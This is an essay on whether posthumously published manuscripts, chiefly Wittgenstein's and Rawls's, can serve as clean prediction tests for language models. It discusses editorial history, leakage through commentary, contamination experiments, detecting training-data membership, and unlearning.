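Wittgenstein's dictations to Francis Skinner, published in 2020, seem at first to be the best remaining test, because they are unlikely to be in the training data of a model with a 2019 cutoff. Skinner, a student and close friend of Wittgenstein, took the dictation in the 1930s and died in 1941. That October, Wittgenstein posted the papers to their friend Louis Goodstein to be considered for publication, according to the British Wittgenstein Society's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, an announcement of the edition. Goodstein seems to have done nothing with them. They reached Trinity College in 2002, and Arthur Gibson and Niamh O'Mahony edited a large portion of them for the 2020 edition.

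Much of the volume is nevertheless familiar. Kienzler (2023), in the review *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, compared the volume's 250 pages of new text with the Blue and Brown Books and found parallels almost everywhere. The first dictation, known as the Pink Book, starts from Augustine on learning language, but its builders use "bricks, arches, cylinders" where the Brown Book has "cube, brick, slab, column". A set of lecture notes uses the grocer example with bananas instead of apples, so a model that predicted apples would still get the philosophy right despite missing that detail. Another dictation reworks notebooks on private experience, excerpts of which Rhees published in 1968.

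Kienzler says the Norwegian Notebook may be the most surprising piece. The writer looks at a towel hanging from a nail, draws it exactly, and asks what the drawing is a record of, then turns to how hard it is to find words for the colour of the sky. For a model with a cutoff before 2020, the notebook would be a better test than the rest of the volume. But every text in the collection is in Skinner's handwriting, so an examiner would first have to decide how much of the wording, and perhaps of the thinking, was Wittgenstein's.

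### Books that the executors made

Holding out one published book as a test and letting the model learn from the others makes less sense for Wittgenstein than for most philosophers, whose books are separate pieces of work. He finished none of the books in the first table, and his executors decided the boundaries, order or titles of several of them.

Even the *Investigations* is partly the work of its editors. Wittgenstein had nearly completed Part I, but Anscombe and Rhees added Part II from a later typescript. They did so because of what he had told each of them when they visited him in Dublin, though he left no written instruction. Scholars have argued about the decision ever since, and the 2009 English edition renames Part II "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment".

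*Zettel* (German for "slips of paper") comes from a box of cuttings. Wittgenstein had clipped some of them together, and the editors kept those groups. Anscombe's husband, the philosopher Peter Geach, arranged the rest, and critics complain that readers cannot easily tell his arrangement from Wittgenstein's. For *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, the executors chose passages from several years of manuscripts and had doubts as they did so. Anscombe thought some of their cuts had removed material essential to the passages they kept. Rhees and von Wright later revised and extended the book.

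Rhees intervened most heavily in *Philosophical Grammar*. He set out to produce the book Wittgenstein would have written if he had carried out his corrections to the Big Typescript. Rhees left out the whole chapter on the nature of philosophy because he thought people would quote it without understanding it. The chapter came out in 1989. Kenny, who translated *Philosophical Grammar* into English, listed Rhees's editorial decisions for an introduction, but Rhees refused to let him print the list there. Kenny thinks Rhees's text is one of many orderings that could claim Wittgenstein's authority. A model that correctly predicted the book's structure would have predicted Rhees's editorial decisions.

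The executors also influenced the order in which the texts appeared. In 1952 Rhees argued against publishing the Big Typescript next, because readers would expect to find Wittgenstein's later views in it and it "would give a false impression". He raised a similar objection to the typescript that became *Philosophical Remarks*. So the executors held back two texts from the early 1930s partly because the views in them conflicted with the *Investigations*. As a result, the editions available in 1960 made Wittgenstein look more consistent than he was. A model trained only on those editions would have learned from that misleading picture, and the persistence baseline would look better on them than on later ones.

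The contents of a held-out book can also appear in other books the model is trained on. Erbacher reports that more than half of the remarks in Part II of the *Investigations* come from the manuscripts behind the first volume of *Last Writings*. If a researcher held out *Last Writings* and trained on the *Investigations*, many of the answers would already be in the training data.

Ms-176, a notebook from the last year or so of Wittgenstein's life, presents the opposite problem. Pichler's table shows that the editors distributed its contents among three books, *On Certainty*, *Remarks on Colour* and the second volume of *Last Writings*, which they published over 23 years. The editors said that Wittgenstein himself had marked off the topics. But Rhees objected to presenting *On Certainty* as a new work, arguing in a 1970 letter that Wittgenstein was returning to a line of thought he had pursued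 for years. If Rhees was right, a reader of the earlier writings could predict much of *On Certainty*, and a model's good score on it would be less impressive than if the book were a new work.

A sound test would hold out families of remarks instead of books, where a family is every version of a remark from the first notebook to the last typescript. The researcher would either train on the whole family or test on one version from it. Bergen publishes a spreadsheet with information on every remark, which would help with dating them, but working out which remarks descend from which would take longer. Pichler complained in 1997 that there was still no complete account of where the individual remarks in the *Investigations* came from, although it is Wittgenstein's most closely studied book.

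### What a computer comparison found

Mihail, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *From the Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus to Later Wittgenstein*, compared 16 of the published texts by computer to see whether they would group by date, original language or translator. The study measures how similar the books are and doesn't test a model's predictions, but it illustrates what happens when each book counts as one work.

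They made three comparisons, all on English texts. The first counted function words such as "the" and "of", which writers use largely without thinking and can identify an author's style. The second used words that are common in one text and rare in the others, as a rough guide to subject matter. For the third, they cut each book into passages of up to 512 tokens, sorted the passages by topic using BERT, an early language model, and compared how many passages each book had on each topic.

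The texts' function words grouped them mostly by period, by language and by how Wittgenstein had produced them. The researchers were surprised that the *Blue and Brown Books*, which were preliminary studies for the *Investigations*, did not group closely with it. Translation is a likely reason. Wittgenstein dictated the *Blue and Brown Books* in English, but Anscombe translated the *Investigations* into English, so the comparison was partly between his function words and hers. The two volumes of *Last Writings* also did not group together.

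The researchers found comparing topics much more informative than comparing rare words, and thought that scholars who knew the texts could improve the topic comparison by choosing better labels. They don't mention removing remarks that appear in more than one book, so some of the similarity they measured may come from repeated sentences. They also date the *Investigations* to 1934–35, about ten years before Wittgenstein completed the final typescript. Running the same methods on Bergen's dated remarks would avoid both problems, and the researchers name the Bergen corpus as a long-term goal. A program that finds similar passages could also help with a prediction test by identifying near-duplicates before anyone scores the model.

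### What is left to predict

For a model with a training cutoff in 2026, hardly anything in the Nachlass would make a clean test. As of January 2026, Pichler's table listed no edition for Ts-307 and Ts-308, two dictations from the 1920s or 1930s. Skinner's handwritten copy of the Brown Book is also mostly unpublished, since the 2020 volume includes only its first three pages. Kienzler thinks it may be a later version than the one Rhees printed in 1958, but as a copy of the same book it almost has to be close to the printed text. Margaret Macdonald's notes on Wittgenstein's 1935 lectures are unpublished too, but two other students' versions of those lectures are in print. A researcher could perhaps get a few dozen questions from this material, but most would test whether the model could guess small changes of wording.

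Earlier cutoffs leave much more.

| Training data end in | Important texts still unpublished | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Nearly all of the later philosophy | The model has little besides the *Tractatus* to learn from |
| 1963 | *Philosophical Remarks*, the Big Typescript, *Zettel*, *On Certainty* | Many remarks have later versions in the *Investigations* |
| 1993 | More than half the pages, including most of the manuscript volumes | Near-duplicates, and quotations from the microfilm |
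| 2019 | The dictations to Skinner | Close parallels in the *Blue and Brown Books* |

The 1952 cutoff would give the hardest test. The persistence baseline would be badly wrong, because it would predict that Wittgenstein went on defending the *Tractatus*, but a model would have very little evidence of his later views. Private copies of the Blue and Brown Books circulated during his lifetime, though these would matter only if one were in the training data.

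A cutoff of 1963 looks more promising. The model would have been trained on the *Tractatus* and the *Investigations*, and the examiner could ask what Wittgenstein thought in the years between them. The answer was not obvious even to an expert who knew both books. Von Wright had known Wittgenstein and had been editing his papers for a decade when, in February 1963, he read the Big Typescript from beginning to end for the first time and called it "a terrific experience".

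The examiner would have to discard the remarks that later went into the *Investigations* and look for ideas that belong to neither book. Schulte's notes on the 1929 manuscripts contain some candidates. Wittgenstein was then asking whether there could be a special language for describing immediate experience, and he was interested in how the meaning of a sentence is connected to the way we would verify it. The second idea would make a poor test question, because members of the Vienna Circle, philosophers who met him in those years, had been crediting him with such a view in print since the 1930s.

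## How does commentary give away a text the model has not read?

A model trained on the Vienna Circle's articles could describe what Wittgenstein was thinking about in 1929 without having been trained on his manuscripts. An examiner who had checked the training data only for the manuscripts would count the answer as a successful prediction.

Commentary leakage is contamination through reviews, introductions, summaries and later scholarship instead of through the text itself. It is harder to control than ordinary contamination because thousands of documents may discuss a single manuscript.

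### How the content gets out

Commentary gives away a text most obviously by quoting it. An article that quotes ten sentences from a manuscript makes those sentences public even if the rest stays unpublished. Scholars pick sentences that are striking or that conflict with what people believed about the author, and a good test would ask about the same sentences. Rawls's "There is no merit before God," for example, is short and surprising, and by itself it answers a test question about merit.

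Summaries cover more of a text. Reviews and editors' introductions explain what a book argues, and an encyclopedia entry may condense it to two sentences. They keep little of the author's wording, but most test questions are about the argument. Summaries can also include odd details, as when Kienzler's review of the dictations to Skinner mentions the bananas in one set of lecture notes. A model trained on the review but not the notes could therefore name the fruit.

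Translations carry quotations and summaries into languages that an examiner may not think to search. This matters for Wittgenstein, who wrote mostly in German. Text can leak between languages in either direction. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models can recall memorized English text when questioned in another language.

Philosophers also have to restate one another's views in order to answer them. Anyone who argues that the young Rawls misread Augustine must first explain how Rawls read him. Such articles can keep appearing long after the reviews have stopped, under titles that mention only Augustine. But if most critics have described a manuscript unfairly, a model that learned from them will predict their version of it and score worse.

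Once scholars become familiar with a newly published manuscript, they start to describe the thinker differently, often without saying why. A new introduction to Rawls might say that his distrust of merit had religious roots without mentioning his undergraduate thesis. A model trained on that introduction would be more likely to predict that the young Rawls thought ethics needed God, but a search of the training data for the thesis's title would miss the remark.

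### Measuring the leak

In principle, leakage is simple to measure. Researchers train one model on everything and an otherwise identical model only on text that was public before the surfacing date. They give both the same test and subtract:

leakage = score with all text − score with earlier text only

This figure includes anything the model learned from the manuscript itself. To isolate the effect of the commentary, the researchers need another model trained on the same data except the manuscript.

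Here is an invented example. A philosopher's notebook surfaces in 2015, and an examiner writes 100 yes-or-no questions about it.

| Forecaster | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model trained on everything up to 2025 | 80 |
| Same, but without the notebook itself | 76 |
| Model trained only on text from before 2015 | 60 |
| Persistence baseline | 52 |

Leakage adds 20 points to the model's score, and 16 of them come from commentary, so deleting the notebook from the training data lowers the score by only 4. The model's top score is 28 points above the persistence baseline. Without leakage, the lead would be 8 points, which could be luck on 100 questions.

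The figure of 16 points may still be too high. The models trained up to 2025 have had ten more years of text on every subject, so they may be better at philosophy in general. The examiner can check this with a notebook that surfaced in 2026, too late for it or any commentary on it to be in the training data. If the model trained without the 2015 notebook beats the pre-2015 model by 5 points on the 2026 notebook, a fairer estimate of commentary leakage is 16 minus 5, or 11 points.

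Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a commercial model. Companies seldom disclose their training data in enough detail to rebuild it, and training a second copy of a leading model without ten years of text would be expensive and attract few customers. An older model from the same company is a poor substitute because it usually differs in size and training methods as well as in its data. A leakage figure for one model also may not apply to another. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites evidence that the same overlap between training and test data affects models differently.

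Researchers can use small models to measure how much commentary on a text raises a model's score on it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each amount of contamination, and the expense limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters. They report that Bordt and colleagues reached 1.6 billion parameters by contaminating different parts of a test to different degrees within a single training run. A company could adapt that cheaper design by taking forty posthumous papers, removing the commentary it can find on a random twenty from the training data, and comparing the model's scores on the two groups.

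An outside researcher could take an open model whose training data end before the surfacing date, then train one copy further on the commentary and another on the same amount of unrelated philosophy. This wouldn't reproduce how a large model is trained on commentary mixed with many other texts, but it would show whether the commentary contains enough information to raise the score.

### What models learn from text about a text

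Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They took 265 articles and short books that models did not know well. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each one, then write about how pairs and trios of them were related. The resulting commentary was 455 million tokens long, about 350 times the length of the originals. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the commentary but not on the works, and then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the works.

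Its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the researchers instead let the original model look up passages from the works during the test, it reached 60.4 percent. The commentary therefore raised accuracy about four-fifths as much as access to the works did.

Training the model on the works themselves made it slightly worse. The researchers suggest that such a narrow set of texts may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways for the model to learn it well. If that is right, a model could learn more about a notebook from the literature on it than from the notebook. However, GPT-4 commented more thoroughly than most humans do. It was given each work and went through the connections systematically, while human scholars tend to return to the same few passages.

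Other researchers have trained models on reworded or translated test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, until a standard search for overlapping text no longer matched them to the originals. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions for sixteen passes. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on translations of the same exam and tested it in English.

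In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on new versions of half the puzzles in a set, with worked answers, then tested it on the other half. The puzzles came from MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic, which consists of logic grids.

| Study | Extra training text | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
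|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | Questions reworded in English | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| | Questions in Chinese | MMLU | 54.8 | 80.9 |
| Yao and colleagues | Questions in Spanish | MMLU | 63.8 | 80.6 |
| | Questions in German | MMLU | 63.8 | 65.3 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | New versions of half the MuSR puzzles | Other half | 66.0 | 86 to 88 |
| | Text on similar topics | MuSR | 66.0 | 65 to 69 |
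| | Reworded versions of half the ZebraLogic puzzles | Other half | 36.9 | 28 to 37 |

The MMLU figures show that a model can learn an answer from one wording, or one language, and give it in another. They are close to a worst case, because the training text contained every question with its answer. German itself was probably not the reason for the small gain from the German version, since the other model that Yao and colleagues tested, Qwen1.5 7B, went from 60.1 to 73.2 percent after training on that version. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against the worry that commentary on Wittgenstein gives away his unread texts.

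On MuSR, the model improved as much on puzzles it had never seen in any form as on the ones it had trained on. Similarly, commentary on the first half of a notebook might help a model answer questions about the second half. But MuSR puzzles share a format, while a philosopher's notebook may change subject on every page. Text on similar topics gave the model no clear benefit. That result is more relevant here, and it suggests that general philosophical writing from the same period would not reveal a manuscript's contents unless it addressed the same questions.

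### Learning from hints

A revised description of a thinker gives a model less information than any of this, because it contains neither the questions nor the answers. The most similar experiments gave models hints and tested whether they could work out the rest.

In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements about five cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these unnamed cities and a real, named city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement was enough to identify an unnamed city. The researchers later asked the model which city a label stood for, without showing it the distances again, and it answered correctly 56 percent of the time.

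The model did much worse when it had to work out which two of five arithmetic rules had produced a set of unlabeled numbers. It beat the researchers' baseline but usually failed, and they called the ability unreliable for complex patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so current models can probably do better still, but a philosopher's change of mind is much messier than a location on a map.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, used descriptions of character, which are more like a portrait of a thinker. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always answered in German, another gave wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and the third used words that began with vowels. They then put samples of one chatbot's replies into the conversation as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked GPT-4o its name. GPT-4o could identify only the chatbot that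 spoke German.

In their other experiment, they trained GPT-4o on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. It learned the pattern more strongly if it had already learned the description of the chatbot that spoke this way. A description of a thinker might have a similar effect. Learning that Rawls had once been deeply religious would not reveal what the thesis said, but it might help a model detect the religious echoes in *A Theory of Justice*.

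### Is ordinary commentary too thin to matter?

A sceptic could reply that all these models were trained on enormous amounts of relevant text. If GPT-4 wrote as much per page about Rawls's 169-page thesis as it did for Yang, Band and colleagues, it would produce about 59,000 pages of commentary. *Connecting the Dots* used about 5,000 statements for each hidden city. A few dozen reviews and articles among ten trillion tokens might teach a model almost nothing.

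The study by Schaeffer and colleagues gives this reply its best support. They put between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions, into the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Models trained on ten copies or fewer solved hardly any more problems than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. By then the test made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training text, a larger share than any philosopher's notebook will have. When the researchers reworded the problems, the scores fell back to almost zero. Adding fresh training text also weakened the effect of the copies.

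But these models were tiny and had to write out whole solutions. They could do almost no competition mathematics without help, so they scored only when they reproduced a solution from memory. A model needs to remember only one fact to answer whether the young Rawls accepted the social contract. The copies were also identical, whereas reviewers describe a book in different ways. Yang, Band and colleagues found that a model learned far more from varied descriptions than from the original text.

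Small amounts of contamination look more serious by the researchers' other measure, each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the words of a text. With even one copy of MATH in the training data, almost every model reached a lower loss on the test than the researchers estimated any amount of training without it could achieve. An examiner who scores a model by how well it predicts a manuscript's exact words would therefore have to worry about a single copy in the training data, or perhaps about a few long quotations.

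Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 examples in real training data restated any given item in a popular programming test. When they mixed new versions of MuSR puzzles into ordinary training examples at this rate, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on puzzles the models had not seen. But scholars restate the contents of a notebook far less often than programmers solve the same small problems. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean roughly four billion tokens about each question.

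A model's exposure to commentary also depends on how its developer processes the training text. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often use models to reword training text on a large scale. A review that appeared once on the web could then appear in the training data in many different wordings, which seems to be how models learn best.

Commentary probably gives away the main claims of a famous manuscript, but not those of an obscure one. Yang, Band and colleagues found that each doubling of the commentary added roughly the same number of points, and they cite research suggesting that a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements to learn a fact. Textbooks, lecture notes, blog posts and encyclopedia entries in several languages can easily restate a famous manuscript's main claims that many times, but a letter that one scholar paraphrased in a conference volume will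 not get that much coverage.

Most manuscripts fall somewhere in between, and within a single test, commentary covers some answers more widely than others. Many people who have never opened Rawls's thesis know that he was once religious, but far fewer know that he took the term "egotism" from Philip Leon. An examiner could count how many accessible sources give the answer to each question, and report the model's scores separately for widely and rarely reported answers. If the model does well on the widely reported answers but no better than the baselines on the rarely reported ones, it probably learned its answers from commentary. The questions with rarely reported answers will often be less interesting, because scholars repeat the surprising claims most.

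### Why deleting the manuscript is not enough

Deleting a manuscript from the training data and retraining the model may not stop the new model from completing passages of it word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to about 40 percent of the passages.

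The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Much of what remained was predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals.

A filter that strict might remove most quotations from a manuscript, but it would leave the summaries. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters that several AI companies have described against the restated test items they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likewise argues that discussions of a test question can still lead a model to the answer after the question itself is deleted. The equivalent discussions of a manuscript are its reviews and replies, and hardly any of them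 share long runs of words with the original.

Someone could instead search for everything that mentions the manuscript and delete that too. This would catch most reviews but miss introductions that draw on the manuscript without naming it. *Connecting the Dots* raises the same problem for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, because other documents may still contain enough hints for a model to infer it after the explicit statements are deleted. Deleting everything scholars have written about Rawls since 2006 would remove the hints, but it would also remove nearly two decades of work on the books the model is supposed to predict from.

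If a model's training data ends before the manuscript surfaced, researchers don't need to search the data for commentary on it or guess how much that commentary revealed, provided every document in the data is as old as its label indicates.

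## Can anyone tell whether a model has seen a text, or make it forget?

Most manuscripts worth using as tests became public years before today's models finished training. An examiner who wants to use one anyway could look for evidence that it was not in the training data, or try to make the model forget it.

If a manuscript was published very recently, its publication date may be enough to show that a model hasn't seen it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date, because stated training cutoffs are unreliable. The release date can also fail if the company later adds new facts to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. For older manuscripts, the examiner has to investigate whether the model has seen the text.

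### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the manuscript. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has published all of that data, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its OLMo 2 models. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) searched the OLMo 2 data for an entire archive. They wanted to know whether models could fill gaps in the historical record of Black lives, so they needed documents that the models had not learned from. The archive, the Black Writing and Thought Collection, holds 20,686 documents from the early 1700s onward, including letters, speeches, interviews and trial transcripts. The researchers describe it as mostly unpublished but also note that much of it had appeared in print before.

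They split every document into sentences and searched all of OLMo 2's released training data for exact copies of each one. They labelled a document "seen" if its sentences had at least 100 matches in total.

| | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4,499 | 16,187 |
| Total length (tokens) | 30.2 million | 30.8 million |
| Average length (tokens) | About 6,700 | About 1,900 |

The documents labeled seen make up about a fifth of the archive but half of its text, perhaps partly because the threshold is 100 matches regardless of length. A long document with many ordinary sentences like "I don't know" could reach it without being in the training data. The researchers accepted some false alarms in order to be strict, but their rule can also miss documents that are in the training data. If it contained one complete copy of a 60-sentence letter, the search would find about 60 matches and label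 the letter unseen. An examiner checking a philosopher's letters would do better to search for long, distinctive sentences and treat a single match as a warning.

An exact search also misses copies with scanning errors, modernized spelling or different wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a program that finds approximate matches in collections of a trillion words or more. It lists 36 test questions that only the approximate search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that training texts revealed the content of many of them. Spiesberger and colleagues used a program to find the 100 training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then reviewed them. They call their counts lower bounds because reviewing more texts would very likely raise them.

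### Asking the model to complete the text

Companies keep the training data of most leading models secret, so outsiders have to test the models themselves. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) introduced one such test in *Speak, Memory*. They chose 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. They blanked out the name, told the model it had seen the passage in training, and required it to guess it.

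The passages give almost no clue to the names. One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and got every name wrong, and always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6 percent. GPT-4 scored 98 percent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 percent on the first Harry Potter novel and 57 percent on *1984*.

A score like that is strong evidence that the model has learned the book's text, but a low score is much harder to interpret. GPT-4 averaged about 2 percent on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside the US and Britain. It scored higher on books whose sentences appeared more often in web searches, so the test seems to detect mainly texts that appear many times in the training data. A model would probably score about the same on a notebook that appeared there once as on one that never appeared.

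The test also needs some changes for philosophy. A reader can often work out from the argument which philosopher a passage is about, so a model could fill in "Augustine" without having seen the text. The examiner could instead blank out arbitrary details, such as the bananas in Wittgenstein's dictations to Skinner. A model that filled in "bananas" would probably have seen the dictations or a review that mentioned the bananas.

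Another approach is to compare the model's continuation of a text with the real one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one version, in which the examiner gives the model the opening of a document, asks it several times to reconstruct the rest, and measures how much each attempt overlaps with the original. Unusually high overlap suggests that the document was in the training data. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models.

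Sui and colleagues used a similar test to check their labels. They gave OLMo 2 the first 20 sentences of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and had it write the next 25, in five blocks of five. They scored how closely each block's vocabulary matched the original, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.3009 for seen documents and 0.2782 for unseen ones, and the gap was widest just after the opening.

The gap passed several statistical tests, but it is an average over hundreds of documents and is far too small to classify any one of them. It may not come entirely from memory, because documents full of common sentences are both more likely to count as seen and easier to continue.

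Even a word-for-word continuation doesn't prove that the model trained on that text. Liu and colleagues got models to complete six chosen texts by training them on specially prepared data. In one case, the data consisted of fragments too short for a standard overlap search to detect. Near-duplicates such as Wittgenstein's recopied remarks could have the same effect by accident.

After removing the seen documents, Sui and colleagues ran their main experiment on 156 obscure people whose names appeared fewer than 100 times in OLMo 2's training data. They used OpenAI's o3 model to compile timelines of these people's lives. They then hid one event at a time, asked a range of models to supply it, and counted an answer as correct if a program scored it as similar enough to the original. GPT-5-chat did best, at 59.7 percent with its most favorable prompt. Models did best on a person's jobs and positions,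 averaging 44.8 percent, and worst on beliefs, opinions and changes of mind, averaging 24.9 percent. A test based on a philosopher's papers would mostly cover beliefs and changes of mind.

The OLMo 2 models did about as well as comparable models whose training data nobody had searched, so the researchers found no significant sign that those models had benefited from memorizing the archive.

### Estimating from probabilities

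Training a model on a text raises the probabilities it assigns to the text's words. Membership inference means using these probabilities to guess whether a text was in the training data. The simplest method is to average the log probabilities of the text's tokens and guess that it was if the average is high. But predictable prose gets a high average whether or not the model has trained on it. The usual remedy is to compare the average with that of a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the text.

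Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well this works under nearly ideal conditions. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter model with the chosen documents inserted. As the reference, they used the Allen Institute's own version, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

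Their main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the chosen document exactly once. That training raised the probability of each token in the document by about 2 percent on average. Without a reference model, the average log probability ranked a random document the model had trained on above a random one it had not 52 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. With the reference model, the figure rose to 77 percent. But when the researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1 percent of the untrained documents, they identified only 3.8 percent of those the model had trained on.

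Detection improved when the same document appeared several times, as these results for scientific papers show.

| Copies in the training data | Papers detected, with 1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for two or more copies are rough, because each comes from only about 100 pairs. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each document type raised the overall detection rate for documents seen once to 31 percent. Much of that came from short posts on a question-and-answer site, and the rate for scientific papers was only 12.5 percent. An outsider testing a commercial model would not have nearly as good a reference model, and the results might differ for larger models.

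At a detection rate of 3.8 percent, a negative result is very weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a text. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a notebook appeared once in the training data. The test comes back negative for 96.2 percent of documents in the training data and 99 percent of documents outside it, so a negative result should lower the examiner's estimate only to about 49 percent.

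A Nachlass contains many documents, and pooling them makes it much easier to detect whether a model trained on them. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80 percent of the time. But each text must be paired with similar writing that the model definitely did not train on, which is difficult to find, and there is hardly any for Wittgenstein.

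The test can give badly wrong answers when the comparison texts are less similar. Most of the text that the researchers inserted came from scientific papers, and training on it also raised the probability the model gave to other scientific papers it had never trained on. This effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers the model hadn't trained on with posts from the question-and-answer site, more than 99.9 percent of trials wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of Wittgenstein scholarship might predict one of his notebooks so well that it seems to have trained on the notebook, even if it hasn't.

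### Why finding nothing proves little

A model that fails to recall something when asked one way may recall it when asked another. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for Apple's share price at the end of each month since 1990. When they gave it only the company and the date, it was off by 36 percent on average, which might suggest that it had not memorized the prices. When they added the prices from the two previous months, the average error fell to 6 percent.

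Much of that improvement requires no memory, since anyone who knows last month's price can make a reasonable guess at this month's. For months after its training data ended, GPT-4o's error was about 4 percent when it was given the earlier prices. The direction of change is better evidence of memorization. Before the cutoff, adding the earlier prices raised the share of months in which GPT-4o got the direction right from 73 to 84 percent. After the cutoff, the share with those prices added was only 56 percent, though this covers only about ten months. The extra context therefore probably brought out some memorized information that the question alone had not.

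Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorized. A model that can't say what Rawls's undergraduate thesis argued might still recall much of it when given the opening paragraph, and a prediction test could easily include that paragraph.

Hiding the author's name is not a reliable precaution either. The same researchers removed names, dates, places and numbers from the opening statements of 74 Apple earnings calls. GPT-4o identified the company every time, and the exact quarter and year in 93 percent of cases.

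### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An examiner who suspects that a model has learned about a manuscript could tell it to answer as if the manuscript had never surfaced. In the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, a similar instruction removed about half of the models' advantage overall, but 91 percent of it on business questions and only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would work worst on a manuscript's most famous claims.

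Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering, and about 98 percent of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date the researchers had set. The models still did better than they should have. Models trained to reason referred to later material slightly less often than the others, but had a larger unexplained advantage.

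The wording of the instruction matters too. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leaked less later information when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume it was that date. Both instructions set the same boundary, so the models seem to respond more to the phrasing than to a stable representation of what people knew at the time.

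Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that the position of the instruction can also matter. They asked GPT-4o about past US economic growth and told it not to use anything from after 2010. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was right 98 percent of the time about whether growth in later quarters had exceeded 2.5 percent. When they repeated the instruction in the question, it declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69 percent of the rest.

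The lower score may indicate success, but it could also mean that the model was imitating a less informed forecaster. Similarly, in philosophy, if a model told to answer as of 2005 predicts that the young Rawls was a secular liberal, it might be reasoning from the published books, or it might contain information about the thesis and be imitating a reader in 2005.

### Removing knowledge after training

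Unlearning means changing a trained model's parameters to remove a piece of knowledge. This would take far less computation than training a new model without the manuscript. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, considers unlearning as a way to study how literature might have developed if certain books had never existed. In the most encouraging example, from 2023, Eldan and Russinovich removed Harry Potter from a seven-billion-parameter model with about an hour of further training on one graphics processor.

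But a model that no longer talks about Harry Potter may still differ from one that never learned about him. Wilkens cites a 2024 study by Maini and colleagues in which no existing method made a model behave as if it had never learned the material. A prediction test needs a model that does, because even a trace of the manuscript could affect the model's answers.

More recent work hasn't solved the problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, distinguishes between models that only stop producing the information, models in which the knowledge is weaker, and models that have truly forgotten it. It places most of the common training-based methods in the first group and calls true forgetting an open challenge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from September, also warns that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily mean better removal.

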